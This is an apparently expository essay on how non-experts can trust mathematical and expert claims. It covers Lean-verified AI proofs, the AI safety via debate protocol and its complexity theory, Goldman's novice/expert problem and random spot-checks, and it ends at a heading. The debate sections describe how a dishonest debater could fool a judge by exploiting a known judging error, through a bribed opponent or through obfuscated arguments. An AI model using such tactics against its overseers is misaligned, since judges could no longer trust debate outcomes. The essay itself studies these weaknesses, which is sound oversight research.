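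*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* offers a different reason for rejecting these proofs. Most epistemologists deny that someone holding one of a million lottery tickets *knows*, before hearing the result, that it has lost. If a probabilistic proof could give knowledge, the paper argues, people would also know some propositions of this kind on the odds alone. Easwaran had already contrasted the two cases. The ticket holder would have the same evidence if the ticket had won, whereas Rabin's test would almost certainly have given a different result if the number had been composite. This difference helps, but someone who knows that *n* is prime can infer that their ten picks did not all miss the witnesses of a composite number, and only the odds support that conclusion. A novice who just has to decide what to do can probably leave the question open and act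 on a credence of 99.99%.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean is a computer language in which people or AI systems can write a proof in enough detail for a program to check every step. The novice doesn't have to follow the steps, the check involves no random choices, and anyone with a big enough computer can repeat it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that nobody then has to take OpenAI's word for the mathematics. Even experts use such proofs this way. Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem in quantum information in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed OpenAI's proof of the stronger form correct before studying it, partly because there was reportedly a Lean version.

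The novice still has to trust the software, and Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness. Anthropic lists two independent external checkers for its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which reduces the risk that a bug in one program let an error through. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. The mathematician behind the blog Xena ran out of memory trying to check that proof, and declined to vouch for it until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores.

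It is harder to check that the formal statement means what its readers think. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof. Of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a novice who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

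Reading the statement can itself take expertise. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the exceptional "sporadic" groups, and considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A mistaken definition would often make such a theorem false, so no proof of it would pass the check. But a proof could still pass if the mistake left the theorem true but too weak.

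That happened with quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. OpenAI's model produced a proof that the theory exists in four dimensions. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the formal verification ended on 16 October, and *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) gives the length of the written version as 1,147 pages. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, then reviewed the work. On 3 November they were still comparing its definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics.

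Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether it proves the theorem OpenAI announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. A novice who had run the checker on the first version in October would have been right to believe the formal theorem, but would have needed someone who knew the physics to notice that it fell short of the announcement.

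## How a debate between two provers reaches PSPACE

A novice who cannot find the weak point in an expert's case can ask a rival expert to look for it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems this way. In their *debate game*, two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The debater who a human judge decides gave the most true and useful information wins, and the other loses.

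Irving and colleagues' central claim is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. A debater can refute a hundred-step argument by showing that a single step is wrong. They tried the game on pictures of handwritten digits, but much of their case for it came from complexity theory. If both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE by listening to them.

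### Counting the primes up to 16

There are six prime numbers from 1 to 16, namely 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven, and Bob denies it. The judge can tell whether a given number is prime but has time to test only one. So Alice has to split the range in half and say how many primes each half contains, and Bob picks the half he wants to dispute. They repeat this until one number is left.

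| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules against Alice.

Splitting the ranges differently would not have helped Alice. Two correct counts would have added up to six, so at least one of her counts had to be wrong. The same holds at every later split, so Bob can always pick a wrong count. If she had claimed six, she could have given correct counts at every split, and the last number would have confirmed her claim whichever halves Bob picked.

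The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count before it, and tests whether a single number is prime. This work hardly increases as the range grows. There are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion, and a debate about that figure takes 40 choices by Bob and one primality test by the judge.

The claim that lying is harder means that the liar loses when both provers play well. Alice may well have the easier job when she lies, because she can make up her counts, while Bob has to know the true ones to pick the right half.

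In the sum-check protocol, random numbers take the place of Bob's choices. Drucker, in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*, describes Shamir's interactive proofs as debates in which one player moves completely at random. But if Bob picked his halves by tossing a coin, he would reach 15 only one time in 16, and with a range of a trillion numbers he would almost never find a single false entry. Random choices are enough in the sum-check protocol only because arithmetization makes a false claim produce errors at almost every value.

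The algebra is unnecessary when an opponent knows where the lie is. The judge only has to settle one ordinary case, so debate is a more promising model for questions that depend on a person's judgement.

### Adding one statement at a time

Without a debate, a polynomial-time judge can solve only the problems in P. If Alice may make one statement, she can supply the evidence the judge needs to check claims in NP as well.

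The judge can settle more kinds of claims if Bob is allowed to reply. Suppose Alice claims that a club could replace its hundred-page rulebook with a ten-page one that gives the same ruling in every case. She writes the ten pages. The judge cannot go through every case, but Bob can look for one where the two rulebooks disagree, and the judge then only has to look up that case in both. In logical terms, Alice claims that *there is* a statement she can make such that, *for every* reply by Bob, the judge will side with her.

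Problems of this form make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, and NP belongs to the first. Each further turn adds a level, a result Drucker credits essentially to Stockmeyer and Wrathall in 1976. Nobody has proved that the levels differ, and if P equalled NP, they would all equal P.

When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE. The proof uses the same halving as the prime debate. Take a computer whose entire state, including its memory and its place in the program, fits into 1,000 bits. It has at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so if it ever reaches the answer "yes", it does so within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, since otherwise it would return to an earlier state and go round in a loop. Alice claims that it does reach "yes", and they debate it as follows:

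1. Alice writes down the state that the computer is in halfway through the run.
2. Bob says which half he disputes, either the stretch from the start to Alice's halfway state or the stretch from there to the end.
3. They do the same with the disputed half, and so on, until only a single step of the computation is left.
4. The judge checks whether the computer really goes from one state to the other in that step.

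If the computer never reaches "yes", no halfway state makes both halves correct, so Bob always has a false half to pick. If the computer does reach "yes", Alice can write down the true halfway state each time. The debate takes 1,000 rounds and produces about a million bits of text, although the computation has up to 10³⁰¹ steps. In general, the length of the debate grows roughly with the square of the memory the computation uses.

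Debates of polynomial length can only decide problems in PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can search the possible debates one at a time, as in the counter game described earlier, and determine who wins if both sides play their best. The two halves of the argument together give DEBATE = PSPACE.

### Alternating machines and private questions

This theorem predates the proposal to train AI systems by debate by about forty years. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) proved it in *Alternation* for an imaginary device they had first presented in 1976, the *alternating Turing machine*. The device can branch into several computations at once. At an "existential" step it accepts if at least one branch accepts, and at a "universal" step only if all of them do. An existential step corresponds to a move by Alice, who needs one good continuation, and a universal step to a move by Bob,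 because Alice has to survive every continuation he might choose.

Chandra and colleagues proved that alternating machines can solve in polynomial time exactly what ordinary machines can solve with polynomial memory. In *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, Feigenbaum (1998) restates this result as a contest between two players with unlimited computing power. The players "argue" for polynomially many rounds, and a polynomial-time referee then reads the transcript and decides who is right. The debate game has the same structure, except that its judge is human.

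Both debaters hear everything in that game. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied *refereed games*, in which the referee may question each player in private. Feigenbaum reports that in 1997 they proved that a single round of private questions is enough for PSPACE, and that polynomially many rounds are enough for EXP, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is provably larger than P. In 2010, *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* still listed as open the question of which problems such games can decide when the number of turns is fixed at three or more.

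So a referee probably gains a good deal by keeping the players apart, because a player who does not know what the other has been asked cannot tailor its answers to those questions. The judge in the debate game loses this advantage but only has to read one shared transcript, without devising any questions.

### Why one line of play is enough

If Bob makes 40 two-way choices in a debate, the debate could go in 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) different ways, and Alice's strategy has to include an answer for each of them. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) describe each player's strategy as a tree that branches wherever the opponent has a choice. The two trees have exactly one path in common, which is the debate that takes place and the only part of either tree that the judge sees.

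Working backwards from the end of the debate shows why one path can be enough. Every finished debate is a win for Alice or for Bob. When one move remains and it is Alice's turn, she is winning if at least one of her moves leads to a win for her. If it is Bob's turn, she is winning only if all of his moves lead to a win for her. The same rule applies one turn earlier, and so on back to the opening claim, so every position in the tree is winning for one of them.

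A player in a winning position always has a move that keeps it, and the opponent has no move that can take it away, so if both play optimally, whoever is winning at the start wins at the end. The judge only needs to recognise a win when the debate is over, not to know who is winning partway through. Similarly, a chess spectator who could not suggest a good move can still recognise checkmate.

But the unexplored branches still matter. If Alice defends the true count of six and wins, the transcript shows four splits and one correctly classified number, but it contains no evidence about the ranges Bob did not pursue. The judge has to infer that Bob would have pursued them if he could have won there.

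### How little the judge has to read

The judge can decide the winner by reading only a small part of the debate. Condon and colleagues imagined a voter who is too busy to follow two candidates in full and hears only a few random "sound bites". They proved that every question in PSPACE has a debate format in which the voter reads a fixed number of bits, however long the debate is, and identifies the winner with high probability. The candidates have to encode their statements so that an error anywhere affects a large part of the text.

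Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much a judge has to read if it tosses no coins and must always be right. They define the *Debate Query Complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits that such a judge has to look at, counting bits of the question as well as bits of the transcript. For questions of length *n*, their main theorem is:

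PSPACE/poly = the problems whose Debate Query Complexity is at most a constant times log *n*

The suffix "/poly" means that the machine may also consult a note of polynomial length, which must be the same for all questions of a given length. So a judge who can settle a problem by reading a whole debate of polynomial length can also settle it by reading a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

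*Cross-examination* reduces how much the judge has to read. Alice writes out the judge's own calculation in full, and Bob challenges one step of it. If the calculation takes a million elementary logical steps, the judge reads 23 bits. Twenty identify the challenged step, and the other three are Alice's result for that step and its two inputs. A human judge would similarly follow one reference and check one step.

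Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that for a million-bit question the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This is too optimistic because it omits the constant in the theorem. If every bit of the question matters, the judge needs at least about 20 queries. A judge who reads 19 bits, choosing each after seeing the last, can only ever reach about half a million different positions, so some bits of the question could never affect the verdict. The upper bound depends on the length of the judge's calculation. It is 43 bits if that length grows with the square of the question's length, and 63 if it grows with the cube. Both are still tiny fractions of a transcript that may run to billions of bits.

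Letting the judge toss coins would hardly help. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least log *n* − 3 bits. This is consistent with the earlier result about sound bites, because Condon and colleagues let their voter read the whole question and counted only the bits it read of the debate.

Debate reduces how much the judge has to read, but not how much work the debaters do. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, and someone still has to write out those millions of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited power, and judges who rely on human values, among their open problems.

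### What the theorem assumes about the debaters and the judge

DEBATE = PSPACE means that if Alice's claim is true, she has a strategy that wins against anything Bob does, and if it is false, Bob has a strategy that wins against anything Alice does. A novice watching a debate wants to reason in the other direction, from Alice's win to the truth of her claim, but that inference follows from the theorem only if Bob played well.

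Suppose Bob had begun the prime debate by picking 1–8 instead of 9–16. Alice's count of four for that half is correct, so she could have told the truth from then on. The judge would have found the last number to be as she said, and her false claim of seven primes would have won. One wrong choice is enough for Bob to lose, and he has more chances to make one in a longer debate. If he spots the false half 90% of the time and Alice never puts errors in both halves, he wins 66% of debates with four choices but only 1.5% of debates with 40. Even at 99% accuracy, he would lose a third of the 40-choice debates.

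With a single prover, the verifier has to trust only its own coin flips. In a debate, the judge depends on Bob for protection against Alice, so a novice who relies on a debate has to believe that at least one of the two experts is able and willing to expose the other's mistakes.

In the prime debate, Bob can follow one simple rule, "pick a half with a wrong count", which works against every dishonest strategy Alice could use. Game theorists would call this a *dominant strategy*. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) contrasts this with a weaker guarantee, under which Bob can beat each dishonest strategy but may need a different and complicated response each time. The paper argues that the stronger guarantee makes training debaters much more stable. However, Bob can only use the rule if he can tell which count is wrong.

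In the general proof, an expert may need to know a computer's state after 2⁹⁹⁹ steps to tell which half is wrong, and no expert could work that out by brute force. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that a winning strategy may exist that no one can find. They also doubt that AI systems will ever solve the hardest cases of such problems, and think an AI's advantage over people more likely comes from what it has learned about the world. If they are right, the size of PSPACE is a poor measure of what real debates can settle. In some long arguments, which researchers call *obfuscated*, neither debater can find the faulty step.

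The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake, and this assumption is hard to relax because the outcome can depend on a single check. For example, there are 25 primes up to 100, but many people think that 91 is prime, though it is 7 × 13. If Alice knows that the judge makes this mistake, she can claim that there are 26 and give correct counts for every range that doesn't include 91. Bob will then lose whatever he does, even though he is right. If he follows the error down to 91, the judge will side with Alice, and if he chooses a range without 91, Alice's count will be correct.

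Bob also needs a reason to object, and the debate game gives him one by being zero-sum. If the judge rewarded both debaters for agreeing, they could both say seven and end the debate. Cooperation can help honest experts in one respect. Lechner and colleagues show that when debaters have to learn from experience which arguments the judge accepts, there are cases where opponents never learn to give the right answers, while partners learn to after a fixed number of mistakes. But these partners argue in good faith, and a judge who could rely on that would have little need for a debate.

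Finally, the question must have a definite yes-or-no answer. "How many primes are there up to 16?" becomes a yes-or-no question once Alice names a number and Bob denies it. "Is Bali a better place for my holiday than Alaska?" may have no definite answer, because the judge may have no settled preference. In that case neither debater is right, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one to win over the other.

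## Goldman's novice and two experts, read as a debate

The judge of the prime debate knows the rules beforehand and checks only one number at the end. A patient whose two cardiologists disagree has no such rules, and their argument may never reach anything the patient can check. Goldman asked whether someone in this position can have good grounds for trusting one expert more than the other while remaining a novice. This novice/2-expert problem has much in common with the debate game, but the novice and the judge learn different things from seeing one side win.

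### Hardwig's layperson

Goldman was responding to another philosopher, John Hardwig. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that people can be justified in believing a claim if they have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if they don't understand the expert's reasons. Hardwig believed in relativity on this basis, after a "desperate and losing struggle" with first-year calculus.

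On this view, laypeople may raise objections but must let the expert judge them, because the "final court of rational appeal" belongs to the party who knows more. In an interactive proof, the party who knows less makes the final decision. Hardwig also granted that when even the best experts disagree, a layperson has no method for choosing between them and must either suspend belief or pick a side on nonrational grounds.

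In a later paper, Hardwig called the layperson's trust "blind". Goldman took this to imply that laypeople can get knowledge from experts but cannot be rationally justified in trusting them. Goldman's reading is hard to reconcile with the 1985 paper, where Hardwig calls the layperson's belief rationally justified. Goldman's complaint is fairer for cases where experts disagree, since Hardwig offers little help with those.

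Hardwig also held that the layperson has no evidence for the claim itself, since the case for it gets no stronger when one more person hears that an expert has evidence. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes this and proposes that a good reason to think the expert has good reasons is itself evidence. This seems right, at least for the novice, who should consider the claim more likely after getting such a reason, even though the published case for it hasn't changed.

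### What a novice can assess

Goldman defines experts as people who have more true beliefs about their subject, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. They must also know a substantial amount in absolute terms and be able to work out correct answers to new questions. This definition assumes that the questions have true answers. A novice cannot compare an expert's beliefs with the truth, so they need some other sign of who knows more.

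Some of what an expert says is *esoteric*, meaning that it belongs to the field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true. The novice may not understand it, as with "the QT interval is prolonged", or may understand it but have no way to assess it, as with "this drug halves the risk of a second heart attack". *Exoteric* statements lie outside the field, and the novice may be able to check them. For example, anyone can check whether a report on a drug trial names the drug's maker as its sponsor.

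Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a novice in believing its conclusion. In *direct* justification, the novice has good grounds for accepting the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This is difficult when most of the premises are esoteric. In *indirect* justification, the novice watches how the experts argue and infers which of them knows more. One expert has what Goldman calls *dialectical superiority* if she has an apparent rebuttal for everything the other offers and the other never rebuts her. The novice cannot tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but may take this pattern as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise. Quick and smooth answers are a much weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

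Argument is only one of five sources of evidence that Goldman considers:

- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the two experts by people who know the field, including formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

### The game beside the problem

The debate game has a counterpart only for the arguments, and even there the match is loose.

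| Debate game | Goldman's problem | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Novice | The judge follows set instructions, while the novice decides what to pay attention to |
| Alice and Bob | Two putative experts | The game presupposes capable debaters, while the novice does not know whether either expert is genuine |
| Alternating statements | Arguments and rebuttals | One exposed flaw loses the game, while the novice compares whole performances |
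| Last statement, which the judge checks | An exoteric statement | Goldman's experts may never reach one |
| Reward for winning | The experts' interests | The game's designer sets the reward, while the novice has to find out what the interests are |

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) let a debater win by exposing a flaw in any one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. This removes the advantage of making ten bad points in the time it takes to rebut one. The rule suits reasoning in which every step must be correct. It is less fair to an expert who combines several weak pieces of evidence, because one doubtful piece could defeat a sound case. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters in such cases state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it.

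### What the judge loses

A judge who hears only Alice and Bob does not know how many other experts agree with each of them. Goldman shows that knowing this helps only if the experts are at least partly independent. Suppose two experts would each believe a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Learning that one believes it multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the other reached the same view independently, the two together multiply the odds by 16. But if the other is a disciple who believes whatever the first believes, the disciple would have agreed whether the claim was true or false, so the odds rise only by the original factor of 4. Even a thousand such disciples would add nothing, and neither would a less devoted follower who is just as likely to go along with a false claim as with a true one.

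In the debate game, the judge cannot see even independent agreement among experts. If 97 cardiologists agree with Alice and three with Bob, the judge still hears one from each side.

Novices can often find out who pays an expert. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The designer of a debate tries to make this information unnecessary by giving each debater an incentive to expose the other. But if a drug company offers Bob more money for losing than he would earn by winning, he may well lose deliberately, and the transcript might not show why.

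Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because esoteric statements can become exoteric. Few people today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that novices do not. Novices can recognise a good mechanic in the same way, by noticing that the car runs again. Jurors, though, have no opportunity to look up expert witnesses' track records.

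Accurate track records can also mislead. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated a scientific community whose members estimated how often a coin landed heads, some with more error than others. They could all see one another's correctly scored records. When members also adjusted their estimates towards those of the colleagues with the best records, their accuracy fell and the community became worse at recognising its experts, because it settled too early on the opinions of a few. This result concerns reputations within a field. It probably matters less to a patient comparing two surgeons' results, because the patient's choice does not change how the surgeons operate.

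All this evidence would be useful to the judge of a debate, who has to believe that Bob is able and willing to expose a false claim. The judge can hardly learn that from the transcript alone, but might learn it from Bob's credentials, interests and track record. A developer who trains AI debaters can at least match their strength by using two copies of the same model, as Irving and colleagues propose, but a patient cannot match two cardiologists this way.

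### Judging the performance or following the dispute

Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a German talk show that put its audience in the position of Goldman's novice on 27 January 2019. The chest specialist Dieter Köhler denied that slightly exceeding the legal limit for nitrogen oxides was harmful. He had argued that smokers inhale concentrations a million times higher and would die within months if he were wrong. His opponent, an epidemiologist who studied these gases, awkwardly cited numbers and studies. Köhler came across as slightly more convincing, although he had never done research on nitrogen oxides and the overwhelming majority of specialists disagreed with him.

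Grundmann concludes that dialectical superiority has little value as a sign of expertise. If it means having a quick answer to every objection, laypeople can recognise it, but a quack can have it too. If it means having *good* answers, it is a better sign, but laypeople would need expertise to recognise it.

Under the rules of the debate game, the epidemiologist could have picked one step of Köhler's argument and made him defend it, such as his move from "smokers do not die within months" to "small excesses are harmless". A viewer can see the gap in that step without knowing toxicology, because the paper Köhler was attacking was about elderly and ill people, and a gas can harm them without killing smokers within months. Köhler's other charge, that the studies had confused correlation with causation, would have been harder to reduce to a point viewers could judge. The dispute might have ended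 at whether one study had properly allowed for its subjects' incomes, which most viewers could not have judged.

Goldman's novice draws a conclusion about the experts, while the judge follows the dispute towards a step that is exoteric, or at least simple enough to check. But the judge still has to make some inferences about people. In the prime debate, the judge must infer that Bob would have attacked the ranges he left alone if he could have won there. Like Goldman's, this is an inference to the best explanation, but it explains Bob's choice of what to attack rather than a difference in expertise.

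Irving and colleagues also describe an inference like Goldman's. An amateur who watches two Go professionals play can conclude, without understanding the moves, that the winner is probably the stronger player. But a Go game ends with a score that the amateur can count, which the talk show did not have.

### An inference in words the judge does not know

For the judge to have something to check, the dispute has to get down to a step that does not require the debaters' expertise. Irving and colleagues test this with a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, about a subject the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the proof is wrong and names the lemma where the *first* mistake occurs. Bob defends the lemma, and they narrow their disagreement to a short inference in category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics:

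1. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor.
2. Each forgetful functor is unique.
3. Each left adjoint is unique.
4. So the free functor from sets to groups is unique.

Alice accepts the first three statements and rejects the fourth. The judge doesn't know what a functor is, but can still see that the fourth statement follows from the first three. If the zorp is the glim of a frand, there is only one frand, and it has only one glim, then there is only one zorp. So the judge rules against Alice.

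Once Alice has named a lemma as the first mistake, she cannot switch to another if that one holds up. Otherwise she could go on objecting for thousands of pages. By calling it the first mistake, she also accepts everything before it, so Bob can rely on the earlier steps.

The example shows that Goldman is a little too pessimistic. He says novices are badly placed to judge whether an expert's evidence supports the conclusion, but here the judge can judge this without understanding the evidence. The judge accepts the premises only because both debaters accept them.

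Irving and colleagues admit that this may leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could make a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw. Their own example nearly contains one. Left adjoints are unique only in the sense that any two match perfectly, much as there is only one *Hamlet* although a library may own six copies. If Alice agrees to the third statement in this sense and then takes the fourth to mean that only one free functor exists, she is right to reject it, but the judge will still rule against her. She could have avoided this by asking what "unique" meant before she agreed. The judge depends on her to notice the ambiguity, because someone who doesn't know what a functor is is unlikely to notice it.

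Other disputes can be narrowed without becoming exoteric. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment with 99 authors, who measured some 300,000 events in photographs and found 47 that involved "charmed" particles. If Bob claimed that at least one of the 47 was not genuine, he could narrow the dispute to a single event in six choices, but the judge would still need training to read the bubble-chamber photograph. Debate also doesn't help if nobody can show the judge the evidence. Irving and colleagues point out that debating whether a coin fell heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

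### From winning to being right

In the debate game, the reasoning from Alice's victory to the truth of her claim goes like this:

1. Alice won, because the last step was as she said.
2. If her claim were false, Bob would have had a way to win whatever she did.
3. Bob would have found it and used it.
4. So her claim is true.

Judges can be wrong about the first premise, as when one thought 91 was prime. People also tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, a habit called *belief bias*.

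The debate theorem supplies the second premise only for claims that the debaters can break down into steps the judge can check. It does not cover a dispute whose last step is reading a bubble-chamber photograph, because a novice judge cannot check that step.

The third premise fails if Bob is less skilled than Alice, does not want to win, or shares her mistake. Two category theorists who learned the subject from the same faulty textbook may both accept a false premise, and then the judge will accept it too. As with Goldman's disciples, agreement between opponents is weak evidence for a claim if they would have agreed on it even if it were false. Two copies of one AI model may be especially likely to share mistakes, because the training that makes them equally strong can also give them the same misconceptions.

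Goldman's novice must instead assume that Alice won because she knows more, and that whoever knows more is more likely to be right. But coaching could explain her win just as well, and Goldman notes that adversarial legal systems support a busy market for a confident manner. Even a real expert may be wrong on the particular question.

Both experts may also be wrong. Suppose Alice says that there are seven primes up to 16 and Bob says five, when there are six. Bob can win by exposing Alice's error, but the judge would be mistaken to conclude that his own answer is right. The judge can avoid this mistake by holding a second debate in which Bob has to defend five and Alice attacks it. Goldman asks only whether a novice can justifiably give *more* credence to one expert than to the other. A patient who gives one diagnosis 30% and its rival 10% has done this, but should still think both experts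 are probably wrong.

### True claims and real experts

A novice could not identify the experts even with a flawless protocol, because the protocol tests claims, and an impostor can make a true claim. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who instantly answers any question Max asks. Grundmann uses Max to show that having many true beliefs does not make someone an expert. Max would also be an excellent prover, because he could phone Andrew and answer every question a verifier asked, and the verifier would be right to accept his claims.

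Srinivasa Ramanujan, as Grundmann describes him, grasped the solutions to many difficult mathematical problems without having proofs of them. A verifier who asked him to justify his steps could therefore have rejected a true claim. A novice who instead kept a record of which of his results others later proved would have recognised his ability.

A patient with a single decision to make may only need to know whether the claim is true. But nobody can hold a debate over every piece of advice, so people also need to know whom to believe next time. A prover's record of passing many tests on different questions is some evidence of expertise, or at least of having a friend like Andrew.

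### Does it take an expert to choose an expert?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, accepts that Goldman's five sources are the right ones to consult and that people do consult them. But Levy argues that when a dispute persists, novices cannot use them well enough to find out who is right, because each source leads back to a question only experts can answer.

Climate contrarians, for instance, often grant that most scientists disagree with them and attribute this to groupthink. To assess that charge, a novice would have to know how much climate scientists rely on one another and how much of that reliance is healthy, since all scientists depend on colleagues' results. Credentials do not settle the matter, because the contrarians have had allies such as Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Looking at interests does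 not settle it either, because the contrarians can reply that many scientists' salaries depend on grants. Track records tend to be least useful in the disputes where novices most need them. Experts still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, so a novice can hardly judge how accurate economists' and epidemiologists' predictions about lockdowns were.

Philosophers call experts who pass judgement on fields outside their own *epistemic trespassers*, and regard their verdicts as unreliable. Levy thinks that novices who try to settle a dispute between experts are doing much the same thing with less knowledge. In practice, people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to its professors. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions can apply the criteria conscientiously and still choose the wrong experts.

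Levy is probably right about most long-running public disputes, but the argument may go too far on debate. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time unless the experts are also skilled debaters. However, human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) corrected mistaken beliefs about scientific discoveries after hearing a debate.

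A fixed protocol avoids part of Levy's objection, because a judge who tests whether 15 is prime is not trespassing on anyone's field. Protocols with a single prover avoid more of it, because the verifier need not assess anyone's competence or motives. The judge of a debate, however, must assess whether Bob is competent enough for his role, and so must rely again on Goldman's criteria, despite Levy's doubts about them.

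Someone also has to establish that the protocol suits the question. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study a human verifier who questions an AI language model and sometimes makes mistakes. They prove that the chance of accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level, given limits on how often a check misses a false claim and how often the person performs the check wrongly. Those limits have to come from each application. For some tasks, a novice can work out the first limit alone. If a conference schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks at least one, checking one at random has at least a 1 in 200 chance of finding a broken requirement. For a claim about heart surgery, the limit would probably have to come from heart surgeons, and a novice who accepted it would be trusting them in just the way Levy describes.

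Levy proposes building institutions that make reliable sources easier to recognise, as trade associations and stock exchanges did when traders could no longer rely on personal reputation. A protocol could be an institution of this kind, and novices could test it without trusting its designers. They would try it on questions whose answers they already knew, plant some false claims, and count how many it missed. The results would give the protocol a track record like an expert's, with a similar weakness, since a protocol that catches every false claim about sudoku may still miss false claims about arteries.

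## Random spot-checks and unpredictable questions

The verifier in a sum-check protocol picks its numbers at random so that the prover cannot prepare for them. People who check experts also rely on unpredictability, in three ways. An auditor with 10,000 invoices opens a few dozen without announcing in advance which ones. A detective asks about something the suspect probably has not rehearsed. A magistrate questions two witnesses in separate rooms so that neither can adjust their story to match the other's.

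### How many checks are enough

Suppose that a fraction *e* of the invoices is faulty. An invoice picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *e*. If the auditor puts it back and picks again, the next one is sound with the same probability, whatever came before. So the probability that *k* checks miss every fault is

(1 − *e*)ᵏ

If 10% of the invoices are faulty, 44 random checks leave a chance of just under 1% of missing every fault. If 1% are faulty, it takes 459 checks to get below 1%, and if 0.1% are, it takes about 4,600. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed is 4.6 divided by *e*, the fraction of invoices that are faulty. It doesn't depend on the total number of invoices, so 44 checks work as well for a billion invoices as for a thousand.

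A few random spot-checks are very unlikely to find a single fault in a long proof. If one step in a million is wrong, a checker who never repeats a step has to check 990,000 of them to have a 99% chance of finding it. After 44 clean checks, a novice can be fairly confident that less than a tenth of the steps are wrong. That may be enough for checking stock in a warehouse, but a proof fails if any step does. The sum-check protocol avoids this problem because arithmetization spreads a single false claim so widely that random checks are likely to catch it. Without such algebra, random checks suit arguments that can survive a few bad steps, and checkers can sometimes do better by sampling some parts more heavily than others.

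The formula also assumes that the checker recognises every fault they see. If they notice only a fraction *d* of the faults they look at, the chance of missing everything rises to (1 − *de*)ᵏ. With *e* at 10% and *d* at one half, it takes 90 checks instead of 44 to bring that chance below 1%. If *d* is zero, no number of checks will help, and *d* may be close to zero for a novice checking the steps of a cardiologist's reasoning.

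The choice also has to be random, which the inspector can ensure by rolling dice. People who try to choose at random on their own tend to avoid repeating themselves, and an inspector who never visits the same village two years running gives each village a year without risk of inspection after every visit.

### Audits of village roads

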